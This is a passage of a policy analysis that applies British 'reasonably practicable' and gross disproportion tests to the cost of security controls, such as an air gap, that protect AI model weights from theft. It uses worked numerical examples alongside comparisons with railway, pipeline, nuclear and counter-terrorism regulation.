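Other industries treat close results in a similar way. UKOPA gives a fictional example in which protective slabs over a rural pipeline have a ratio of 10.1. It calls this borderline and tells the pipeline company to check that all its assumptions err on the side of safety. If they do, the company may decide against the slabs. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates railway safety, also warns in *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025) that small changes in the assumptions should not unduly influence a decision.

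The AI developer gains little from UKOPA's concession. If it cautiously assumes that a theft would do $30 billion of harm, the air gap's ratio falls to 7.8 and the developer must build it. The developer could also raise its cost estimate, because ORR allows for optimism bias, the tendency of project planners to underestimate costs. But adding 25% for overruns raises the original ratio only to 14.7, less than half of what the sensitivity rule requires.

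### Starting with the air gap

If the developer considers the air gap first, the air gap halves a 10% chance of theft and averts $1 billion of harm a year. Its ratio is then 8, so the developer must build it. The other two controls also pass when considered afterwards, so all three are compulsory.

| Control | Ratio if taken first | Ratio if taken last |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | 0.75 | 1.8 |
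| Two-person rule | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| Air gap | 8 | 11.8 |

With a factor of 10, the order changes the result only for the air gap.

Much of HSE's guidance favours considering the air gap first. HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable*, a guide for inspectors who assess designs, recommends starting with the safest practicable option. The duty holder should move to the next safest only after showing that the first is not reasonably practicable. Starting with the cheapest control and stopping when the next one looks expensive reverses this procedure.

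HSE also says that each option should be compared with "the present situation". For a developer that has none of the three controls, this gives the ratios in the table's middle column, and all three pass. A developer that already restricts access and has a two-person rule starts from a 6.8% chance of theft, so its air gap has a ratio of 11.8. The more careless company therefore has to build the air gap, while the more careful one might not have to. This difference is partly justified because the careless company has more risk to remove, but it rewards a developer for installing the cheap controls before a regulator asks about the expensive one.

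For a new data centre, HSE starts from good practice, which already includes some form of restricted access. If good practice includes nothing else, the air gap averts $800 million a year and its ratio is exactly 10. That does not exceed the factor, so the developer must build the air gap. If good practice also includes two-person approval, the ratio is 11.8, which exceeds the factor, so the developer does not have to build it. An $8 billion decision could therefore depend on whether a regulator thinks two-person approval is established practice among AI developers.

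The same thing can happen outside AI. In another of UKOPA's fictional examples, a company can patrol a suburban pipeline more often or lay slabs over it. UKOPA compares each measure with the same initial risk and gets a ratio of 4.1 for the patrols and 3.4 for the slabs. It says that a combination may be appropriate but does not calculate the ratios for one. Suppose each measure removes the same share of the remaining risk as it did of the initial risk. The company could refuse the patrols if it had already laid the slabs, because the patrols would then have a ratio of about 23, but if it started with the patrols, the slabs would have a ratio of about 8.6 and it would have to do both.

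Order matters in these examples because the controls overlap. If the air gap stopped only theft over the network and the other two controls stopped only theft by employees, the air gap would avert the same harm whatever else was in place, and its ratio would be 8 in any order. Real controls partly overlap. An air gap mainly stops remote attackers, but a shorter access list also gives those attackers fewer accounts to steal.

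The most defensible order for overlapping controls puts restricted access and the two-person rule first. Both pass the test wherever they come in the order, so the developer has to adopt them anyway and would never use the air gap without them. The air gap should therefore be judged by what it adds to those two controls, which on these numbers is $680 million a year. A regulator that followed HSE's wording literally could still insist on the ratio of 8, and no court has decided between the two.

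### Bundling controls and splitting them

As a single package, the three controls cost $8.8 billion and avert $1.32 billion of harm a year. The ratio of cost to harm averted is 6.7, so the package passes the test even though the air gap fails when the developer considers it last.

HSE's rules on combinations, read literally, also support this, because the package leaves less risk than any other mix of the three controls. But the package shows why a regulator should judge controls together only if they don't work separately. With a factor of 10, the package could cost up to $13.2 billion and still pass the test. The air gap could account for $12.4 billion of that, which is 18 times the value of the extra harm it prevents beyond the other two controls. The developer would have to pay that much only because restricted access prevents so much harm for its cost.

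Splitting a control into parts can also change the result. Suppose isolating only the cluster that holds the developer's unreleased models would cost $2 billion a year and remove 30% of the risk remaining after the first two controls. Isolating everything else would cost the other $6 billion and remove the other 20%.

| Part of the air gap | Cost per year | Harm averted per year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
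| Cluster with unreleased models | $2 billion | $0.41 billion | 4.9 |
| All other systems | $6 billion | $0.27 billion | 22 |
| Whole air gap | $8 billion | $0.68 billion | 11.8 |

Under HSE's location-by-location rule, the developer could refuse the whole air gap but would have to build the first part. ONR also wants duty holders to document both partial options and combinations. Railways have long faced the same choice. Evans (2013) notes in *The economics of railway safety* that a safety device may be worth its cost on some parts of a network but not others, depending on factors such as speed and traffic.

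ORR applies a similar principle to equipment. If a precaution is proportionate for one dangerous machine, a company that owns many such machines must take it for each of them, regardless of the total cost. This works for machines because a guard on one protects its operator whatever happens at the others. It works badly for several copies of the same weights, because an air gap around one copy achieves little if a thief can take another. A regulator should therefore treat all the places that hold one model as a single activity.

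A developer must not split the risk instead of the control. Suppose that five classes of attacker contribute equally to the $2 billion of expected harm, and that the air gap halves the risk from each, averting $200 million per class. Comparing the full $8 billion with each class separately gives a ratio of 40 for each, although the true ratio is 8. CER calls this "salami slicing" and warns against it. The analyst has to add up the benefits across all five classes before comparing them with the cost.

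### A cheaper control that does most of the work

The case for the air gap is much weaker if the developer can limit outbound bandwidth instead. Suppose a limit costs $500 million a year and removes 35% of the risk left after restricted access and the two-person rule. It would avert $476 million of harm, so its cost would be about 1.05 times the harm averted, and it would be required under any disproportion factor of 2 or more.

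The table follows HSE's procedure of starting with the safest option and stepping down. An air gap is assumed to make the bandwidth limit redundant. The last column shows the money saved at each step divided by the harm that the step adds.

| Option | Cost per year | Expected harm that remains | Saving ÷ added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access, two-person rule and air gap | $8.8 billion | $0.68 billion | – |
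| Restricted access, two-person rule and bandwidth limit | $1.3 billion | $0.88 billion | 37 |
| Restricted access and two-person rule | $0.8 billion | $1.36 billion | 1.05 |
| Restricted access | $0.3 billion | $1.60 billion | 2.1 |
| None of these controls | $0 | $2.00 billion | 0.75 |

Replacing the bandwidth limit with an air gap costs an extra $7.5 billion a year and averts $204 million more harm. The ratio of cost to harm averted is 37, which is above 30, so the developer's case for refusing the air gap passes the sensitivity rule. It failed the rule when the air gap was compared with having neither control.

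A regulator could object that HSE does not accept a significantly lower cost as a reason to choose a less protective option. That rule applies only when the safer option is itself reasonably practicable, and whether the air gap meets that condition depends on what the regulator compares it with. Compared with having no controls, the package with the air gap has a ratio of 6.7 and passes, even though a cheaper alternative exists. Compared with the next safest option, it fails by a wide margin. HSE's design guidance supports the second comparison, because it recommends looking for "step changes in risk or sacrifice" between options as a strong sign of where to stop. Increasing the cost from $1.3 billion to $8.8 billion to remove another 10% of the original risk is such a step change.

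The developer might instead keep the limit and add an air gap. The air gap's ratio would be 18 if it still removed half of the remaining risk, and 39 if it made the limit redundant, as in the table. A ratio of 18 exceeds the factor of 10 but would not satisfy the sensitivity rule, so the developer would need evidence that the two controls overlap.

ONR suggests that a duty holder can sometimes take a simple, quick measure first and a more complete one later. A bandwidth limit is a natural stopgap while the developer builds a secure data centre. But once the limit is in place, the air gap adds less protection, and the developer can argue that it no longer has to finish the air gap. A regulator that wanted the air gap would have to agree both steps with the developer at the start.

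Automatic train protection stops a train whose driver misses a red signal or goes too fast. In 1999 Railtrack, which then owned Britain's railway tracks, adopted a simpler system instead. Railtrack expected it to prevent about 65% of accidents caused by passing red signals, at about 20% of the cost of automatic train protection. If automatic train protection had prevented all of these accidents, each one beyond the first 65% would have cost about seven times as much to prevent as each of the others.

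Evans describes strong institutional, legal and political pressure on railways to adopt measures whose benefits are well below their costs, and considers automatic train protection the best-documented example. An AI developer that chose the bandwidth limit would probably face similar pressure after a theft, even if that choice was lawful.

### Break-even harm

A developer that does not know how much harm a theft would do can work out how large the harm would have to be to make a control compulsory:

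break-even harm = cost ÷ (disproportion factor × fall in the probability of theft).

The air gap, when added last, reduces the yearly chance of theft by 3.4 percentage points. With a disproportion factor of 10, the break-even harm is $8 billion ÷ (10 × 0.034), or about $23.5 billion.

| Decision | Fall in the yearly chance of theft | Break-even harm, factor of 2 | Break-even harm, factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
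| Restricted access, taken first | 2 points | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Two-person rule, taken second | 1.2 points | $21 billion | $4.2 billion |
| Air gap, taken first | 5 points | $80 billion | $16 billion |
| Air gap, taken last | 3.4 points | $118 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Air gap in place of a bandwidth limit | 1.02 points | $368 billion | $73.5 billion |

These figures are easier to argue about than a single estimate of harm, because the developer and the regulator only need to agree on whether a theft would cause more or less than $23.5 billion of harm.

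The earlier estimates of harm fall on both sides of that figure. After allowing for the chance that the thief never misuses the model, the middle case came to about $3.5 billion per theft and the high case to about $310 billion. In the middle case, the air gap has a ratio of 66 when considered last, and even the two-person rule narrowly fails the test at 11.7. In the high case, the air gap's ratio is 0.76, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would require it. The gross disproportion test would require it even in place of a bandwidth limit, where its ratio is 2.4. In the low case, about $80 million per theft, all three controls fail the test, although good practice would still require the developer to restrict access.

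### Which inputs decide the outcome

The harm and the probability of theft affect the results most because they are the least certain. Only their product matters, so a 5% chance of a $40 billion theft gives the same results as a 10% chance of a $20 billion one. The air gap's ratio changes by a factor of almost 90 between the middle and high estimates of harm. Changing the disproportion factor from 10 to 2 has a narrower effect, altering the decision about the last air gap only if a theft would do between $23.5 billion and $118 billion of harm.

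The choice of comparison is the next source of variation in the ratio. With the harm fixed at $20 billion, the ratio is 6.7 for the package, 8 for the air gap if it is assessed first, 11.8 for the air gap if it is assessed last, and 37 for replacing the bandwidth limit. A regulator could remove most of this variation by publishing a rule on the order in which to assess controls before any developer does the calculation.

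The ratio of 37 also depends on how well the bandwidth limit works, which RAND's experts disputed. If the limit removes only 10% of the remaining risk, the ratio for replacing it with an air gap is about 14. If it removes 45%, the ratio is about 110. The ratio also depends on the air gap's cost. If the air gap cost less than about $2.5 billion a year, the developer would have to choose it over the limit.

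A developer can investigate both of these inputs by hiring testers to try to smuggle a large file past the limit and by using a pilot cluster to measure lost productivity. It could not learn from either experiment whether a theft would do $20 billion or $200 billion of harm.

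## Deliberate attackers, unknown probabilities and extreme harms

The worked example assumed that thieves behave the same way whatever the developer does, that someone can estimate the chance of theft, and that the harm is a finite sum such as $20 billion. Critics can object to all three assumptions.

### Thieves who change their plans

The objection about thieves' behaviour goes as follows:

1. A control's benefit depends on how far it reduces the probability of theft.
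2. To estimate that reduction, an engineer assumes that everything else stays the same. This is reasonable for accidents, since a valve does not fail more often because someone has strengthened the pipe next to it.
3. Thieves do react to precautions. They can change route, choose another developer or wait for better tools.
4. The estimate is therefore too high, and the test requires controls that achieve little.

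The premises are true, but the size of the error depends on the thief's next-best option. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance each year of a serious attempt to steal the weights. Hacking over the network succeeds 50% of the time and bribing an employee 20% of the time, and the thief chooses the method more likely to succeed. An air gap would cut the success rate of hacking to 5%, and a two-person rule would cut the success rate of bribery to 4%.

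| Controls in place | Thief's best route | Chance of theft per year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Network, 50% | 5% |
| Two-person rule | Network, 50% | 5% |
| Air gap | Bribery, 20% | 2% |
| Both | Network, 5% | 0.5% |

The air gap cuts the chance of theft by only 3 percentage points, from 5% to 2%, because the thief turns to bribery. An analyst who ignored that reaction would expect a cut of 4.5 points, to 0.5%. If a theft does $20 billion of harm and the disproportion factor is 10, accounting for the reaction lowers the most the developer can be required to spend on the air gap from $9 billion to $6 billion a year.

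The same reaction makes the next control more valuable. The two-person rule removes nothing by itself, but once the air gap is in place it removes another 1.5 points, bringing the total to the full 4.5. So if the regulator judges the two controls together, switching between routes is only sometimes a reason to spend less.

A control that covers every route, such as a limit on outgoing data, loses less of its benefit when a thief switches from hacking to bribery.

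Attackers who wait for better tools are harder to counter. ONR's *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022) warn that adversaries may get better at defeating security technology. If a control loses a fifth of its remaining effect each year, then over ten years it averts only as much harm as it would in about four and a half years at full effect. A cost-to-benefit ratio that would have been 5 at full effect rises to about 11, so a test with a factor of 10 would no longer require the developer to adopt the control.

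Reactions can also increase a control's benefit, because some thieves give up. Brundage hopes to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. Suppose an agency would spend $300 million on an attempt with a 50% chance of success, or $600 million per stolen model on average, and could build an equal model for $1 billion. A control that cut the chance of success to 20% would raise the average cost of a stolen model to $1.5 billion. An agency that cared only about money would then build its own, so the chance of theft would fall to zero instead of falling by 60%. (The agency would still end up with a model, so the control averts only the harm of its having one sooner.)

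For thieves who move to another developer, the earlier answer still holds: the duty has to cover all the developers.

### "Reasonably practicable" in counter-terrorism law

Parliament has already applied the phrase "reasonably practicable" to deliberate attacks. The *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025* covers public premises, such as shops and concert halls, where 200 or more people may be present at once. Whoever controls them must have emergency procedures, such as evacuation and lockdown, "so far as is reasonably practicable". Where 800 or more people may be present, the duty usually extends to measures that make the premises less vulnerable to attack, such as searches, monitoring and protecting information about the building.

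The Act, also called Martyn's Law, became law in April 2025, but the government allowed at least 24 months before the main duties begin, so no court has yet had a breach of them to judge. For now, the best evidence of what the phrase means in the Act is the Home Office's *Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025: Statutory guidance* (2026), which differs from HSE's approach in several ways.

The Home Office defines "reasonably practicable" as "proportionate" and tells venues to weigh a measure's objectives against its "cost, time and difficulty". Recommendation 8 uses the same three words for nuclear safety. The Home Office definition does not mention gross disproportion.

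The guidance also takes into account what a venue can afford, which HSE and ONR ignore. In one example, a rugby club's entry queue is exposed to a vehicle attack. Bollards would cost many thousands of pounds and require a substantial loan, so the club does not consider them reasonably practicable. Instead, it moves the queue to a rear entrance, where a single removable bollard blocks the service road. In another, a hotel delays installing blast-resistant glazing until its next refurbishment because of its budget.

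The most important difference is that the requirements do not depend on how likely an attack is at a particular venue. The Home Office assumes that an attack could happen anywhere. Those responsible for a venue consider how much a measure would reduce harm if an attack occurred.

Treating an attack as certain avoids guessing its probability, but it removes the usual limit on spending. Suppose a barrier costs £50,000 a year and would prevent £20 million of harm in an attack. If the attack is certain, the benefit is 400 times the cost. If the chance of an attack at that venue is one in a million a year, the expected benefit is £20, and the cost is 2,500 times the benefit. HSE's method would not require the barrier in that case. Under the Home Office's approach, the size thresholds and the venue's budget have to limit spending instead.

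A law on model weights could copy the thresholds by setting stricter duties for more dangerous models. Copying the rule on affordability would be a mistake, because a start-up with little money might hold a model as dangerous as Google's, whereas a small rugby club puts fairly few people at risk.

The Home Office takes attackers' choices into account. It sees little point in searching bags at the main entrance if people can walk in unchecked through another door, and it tells venues to treat their measures as a whole system.

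### Nuclear security works differently from nuclear safety

The nuclear industry, where the gross disproportion test is most developed, does not use it as the main rule for theft. According to ONR, malicious acts such as theft and sabotage would not normally count when deciding which preventive measures are reasonably practicable for safety. Operators should still consider how to limit the consequences of such acts.

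Nuclear security has its own law, *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003*, which requires a site to have a security plan approved by ONR at all times and to follow it. Failing to do so is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The duty to have a plan does not include the words "so far as is reasonably practicable", and ONR's guide to ALARP, by its own terms, does not apply to duties without that phrase.

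The government decides which attackers a plan must address by issuing a "design basis threat", which describes the assumed capabilities of malicious groups. Operators design and test their defences against this description, which the government reviews every year and revises every three years. Operators also apply a "graded approach", with more protection where theft or sabotage would have worse consequences. For example, the Regulations put more than 500 grams of unirradiated plutonium in a higher category than smaller amounts.

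Cost still matters, since ONR expects operators to manage risks "proportionately". But ONR tells inspectors not to accept inadequate security on the grounds that the plant will soon close and an improvement is not worth the money. Inspectors should accept a plan that relies mainly on a short remaining life only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed and security is suitable until then. AI developers would make the same kind of argument, but under such a rule a developer could not avoid a control just by predicting that its model would be obsolete in two years.

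The closest parallel to model weights is sensitive nuclear information, because it can also be copied and used elsewhere. The 2003 Regulations originally required some holders of this information outside nuclear sites to maintain whatever security was "necessary for the purpose of minimising the risk" of theft. In 2006 the government replaced that rule with a duty to maintain "appropriate" standards to minimise the risk, according to the explanatory note reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Nuclear Industries Security (Amendment) Regulations 2006* (2006).

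| | Nuclear safety | Nuclear security | Public venues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable | Have an approved security plan and follow it | Have protective measures so far as is reasonably practicable |
| What to prepare for | Reasonably foreseeable accidents | Attackers that the government describes | A terrorist attack, which could happen anywhere |
| Limit on spending | Gross disproportion | Proportionality, graded by consequence | Proportionality, including what the venue can afford |

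British law therefore only partly supports using the gross disproportion test to choose security controls against theft. A duty to do what is "reasonably practicable" can cover deliberate attacks, but ministers chose a different kind of duty where a theft could be catastrophic.

That choice still requires a judgment about probability. If ministers wrote a design basis threat for AI developers, they would have to decide whether to include a state willing to spend $1 billion, and that depends on how likely such an operation is. But they would make the judgment once for the whole industry, with access to intelligence that a private company lacks.

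### Solving for the probability

The probability that a state will steal model weights depends on secret decisions by a few governments, and the known cases are too few to estimate it from past frequency. A critic can conclude that the test gives no answer, or gives whatever answer the analyst wants.

Analysts of counter-terrorism rules face the same difficulty and often use a break-even analysis, like the one for harm in the previous section. They solve for the unknown quantity and ask whether the answer is plausible.

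Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette did this in 2008 for an American rule requiring people who entered the country by land to carry passports or similar documents. They used a commercial risk model to estimate the expected yearly loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion. To justify its cost, the rule had to reduce that loss by 7% to 13%. Halving the estimated loss doubled the required reduction. It was not obvious whether the rule could achieve such reductions, so the analysis did not settle whether it was worthwhile.

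John Mueller and Mark Stewart got a clearer result in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) for the increase in American spending on homeland security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. To be justified, the extra spending would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010, or more than four a day. Few people would think that plausible, though the required number would be much lower for larger attacks.

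For model weights, the break-even value is

break-even chance of theft = cost ÷ (disproportion factor × share of the risk removed × harm).

The table uses the invented costs and effects from the previous section and assumes $20 billion of harm per theft. Each figure is the yearly chance of theft just before the developer adds the control.

| Control | Cost per year | Share of risk removed | Break-even chance, factor of 2 | Break-even chance, factor of 10 |
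|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth limit | $0.5 billion | 35% | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Restricted access | $0.3 billion | 20% | 3.8% | 0.75% |
| Two-person rule | $0.5 billion | 15% | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Air gap | $8 billion | 50% | 40% | 8% |

With a factor of 10, restricted access is required if the developer would otherwise expect more than about one theft every 133 years. The air gap is required only if the developer would expect more than one theft every 12.5 years.

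RAND's figures allow a rough check on the 8%. If a leading state can run 100 substantial operations a year, and half of its attempts on this developer would succeed, then aiming about one operation in 600 at the developer produces an 8% chance of theft. That rate is easy to believe for a company with one of the world's best models. A 40% chance of theft, the break-even value under a factor of 2, is much harder to believe.

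Checking plausibility is harder for theft than for terrorism because a theft is easier to miss than a bombing. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and as Brundage points out, the public may never learn that a company was hacked. A short list of known thefts is therefore weak evidence that thefts are rare.

The break-even probability also depends on the harm, which is uncertain too. At the earlier middle estimate of $3.5 billion per theft, the air gap's break-even probability under a factor of 10 rises to 46%. At the high estimate of $310 billion, it falls to 0.5%. Break-even analysis settles whether a control is justified when the break-even value is extreme, as it was for Mueller and Stewart. Otherwise, it narrows the question that the developer and the regulator have to argue about.

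Many of the remaining cases then depend on who bears the burden of proof. Under a rule like section 40, a developer could not win by saying that nobody knows the chance of theft.

In *Reducing risks, protecting people*, HSE describes its procedures as consistent with the precautionary principle, which means that a lack of certainty is no reason to avoid preventive action. It also says that the consequences of an unlikely but foreseeable event, such as an earthquake, determine whether it deserves consideration. Under this policy, a developer could not dismiss theft by a state merely because it seemed improbable.

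But HSE wrote that document mainly to explain its own decisions, and it is explicitly not guidance on what individual duty holders must do. Precaution also does not determine how much a developer should spend. ONR comes a little closer in its advice on security plans, where it wants operators to offset uncertainty with conservative assumptions, but without "undue pessimism". Someone still has to judge when conservative assumptions become unduly pessimistic.

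### When the harm swamps every cost

The argument from extinction has two premises that are hard to reject outright. The probability that a stolen model would contribute to human extinction is above zero, and extinction would be worse than any other harm the test could cover. The argument's conclusion is that no control can ever be too expensive if that harm is multiplied by its probability and then by a disproportion factor.

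Whether this follows depends on the numbers. At £2.7 million for each of eight billion people, extinction would cause £21,600 trillion of harm, not counting people not yet born. The table shows the most a developer could be required to spend each year on a control that cuts the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point, using a disproportion factor of 10.

| Chance that a theft leads to extinction | Expected harm per theft | Maximum required spending per year |
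|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | £21.6 million | £2.16 million |
| 1 in a million | £21.6 billion | £2.16 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2.16 trillion | £216 billion |
| 1 in 100 | £216 trillion | £21.6 trillion |

Putting a finite value on extinction therefore does not by itself require unlimited spending. If the probability is one in a billion, extinction hardly affects the decision, but at one in 100 the developer would have to spend about seven times Britain's national income each year to remove one percentage point of risk. Nobody can say which row is right, and counting future generations could multiply every figure by 100 or more.

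**Capping the harm.** Parliament could tell developers to value the harm from any theft at no more than, say, £100 billion. The maximum spending in the table would then never exceed £10 billion a year. But a theft that killed everyone would count for no more than one that killed about 37,000 people, and each life lost in an extinction would be valued at £12.50.

The value of preventing a fatality is meant for small reductions in risk. If a theft has a one in a million chance of causing extinction, cutting the chance of theft by one percentage point reduces each person's risk by one in 100 million. At £2.7 million per death prevented, that is worth 2.7 pence to each person, or £216 million in total. Supporters of a cap might argue that £21,600 trillion is meaningless because it is more than 200 times what the world produces in a year, but they need some other justification, because the world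 could easily pay £216 million.

A regulator could place the risk in HSE's unacceptable region, where costs do not decide the matter, so nobody would have to put a monetary value on extinction.

The regulator would still need a limit. Suppose ministers allowed a one in a billion chance of extinction a year, and the chance of theft was 2% a year. The developer would have to show that at most one theft in 20 million would lead to extinction. No developer could, so the rule would amount to a ban on holding the weights. If the regulator instead had to prove that the risk exceeded the limit, it would also fail, and the rule would do nothing. A ban would also give up whatever good the model would have done, and a ban in Britain would not stop a company abroad from building the same model.

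Some chance of extinction from AI would remain even if nobody stole this model, because other companies have similar models and the developer might misuse its own. A control on theft should get credit only for reducing the extra risk that a theft would add.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of extinction is 1% without a theft and 1.001% with one. The theft adds one in 100,000 to the chance of extinction, so an analyst who credited the control with the whole 1.001% would exaggerate its benefit about a thousandfold. Even with the correct figure, a control that cut the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point would avert £2.16 billion of expected harm a year, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer might have to spend £21.6 billion on it.

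This correction is arithmetically sound and a regulator should always make it, but it does not remove the problem. In the worked example, adding the air gap after the other controls costs about £6.2 billion a year and cuts the chance of theft by 3.4 percentage points. With a disproportion factor of 10, the air gap would be compulsory if a theft raised the probability of extinction by more than about one in 1.2 million, even if theft did no other harm. A developer could not determine from any experiment or historical record whether the true figure is above or below that.

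It is also uncertain whether strict isolation would lower or raise the chance of extinction. If isolation slows safety research, an equally tiny increase in the chance of extinction from that delay would cancel the benefit. A developer that cites extinction risk to justify an air gap therefore has to consider the risk the air gap might add.

Nuclear security avoids this calculation. Operators must guard against terrorists who might steal material to build a nuclear weapon, and they base their security on the government's description of the attacker and on the category of the material. If ministers set security for the most dangerous weights in the same way, nobody would need to put a monetary value on extinction, but a developer could no longer refuse a control just by proving that its cost was grossly disproportionate.
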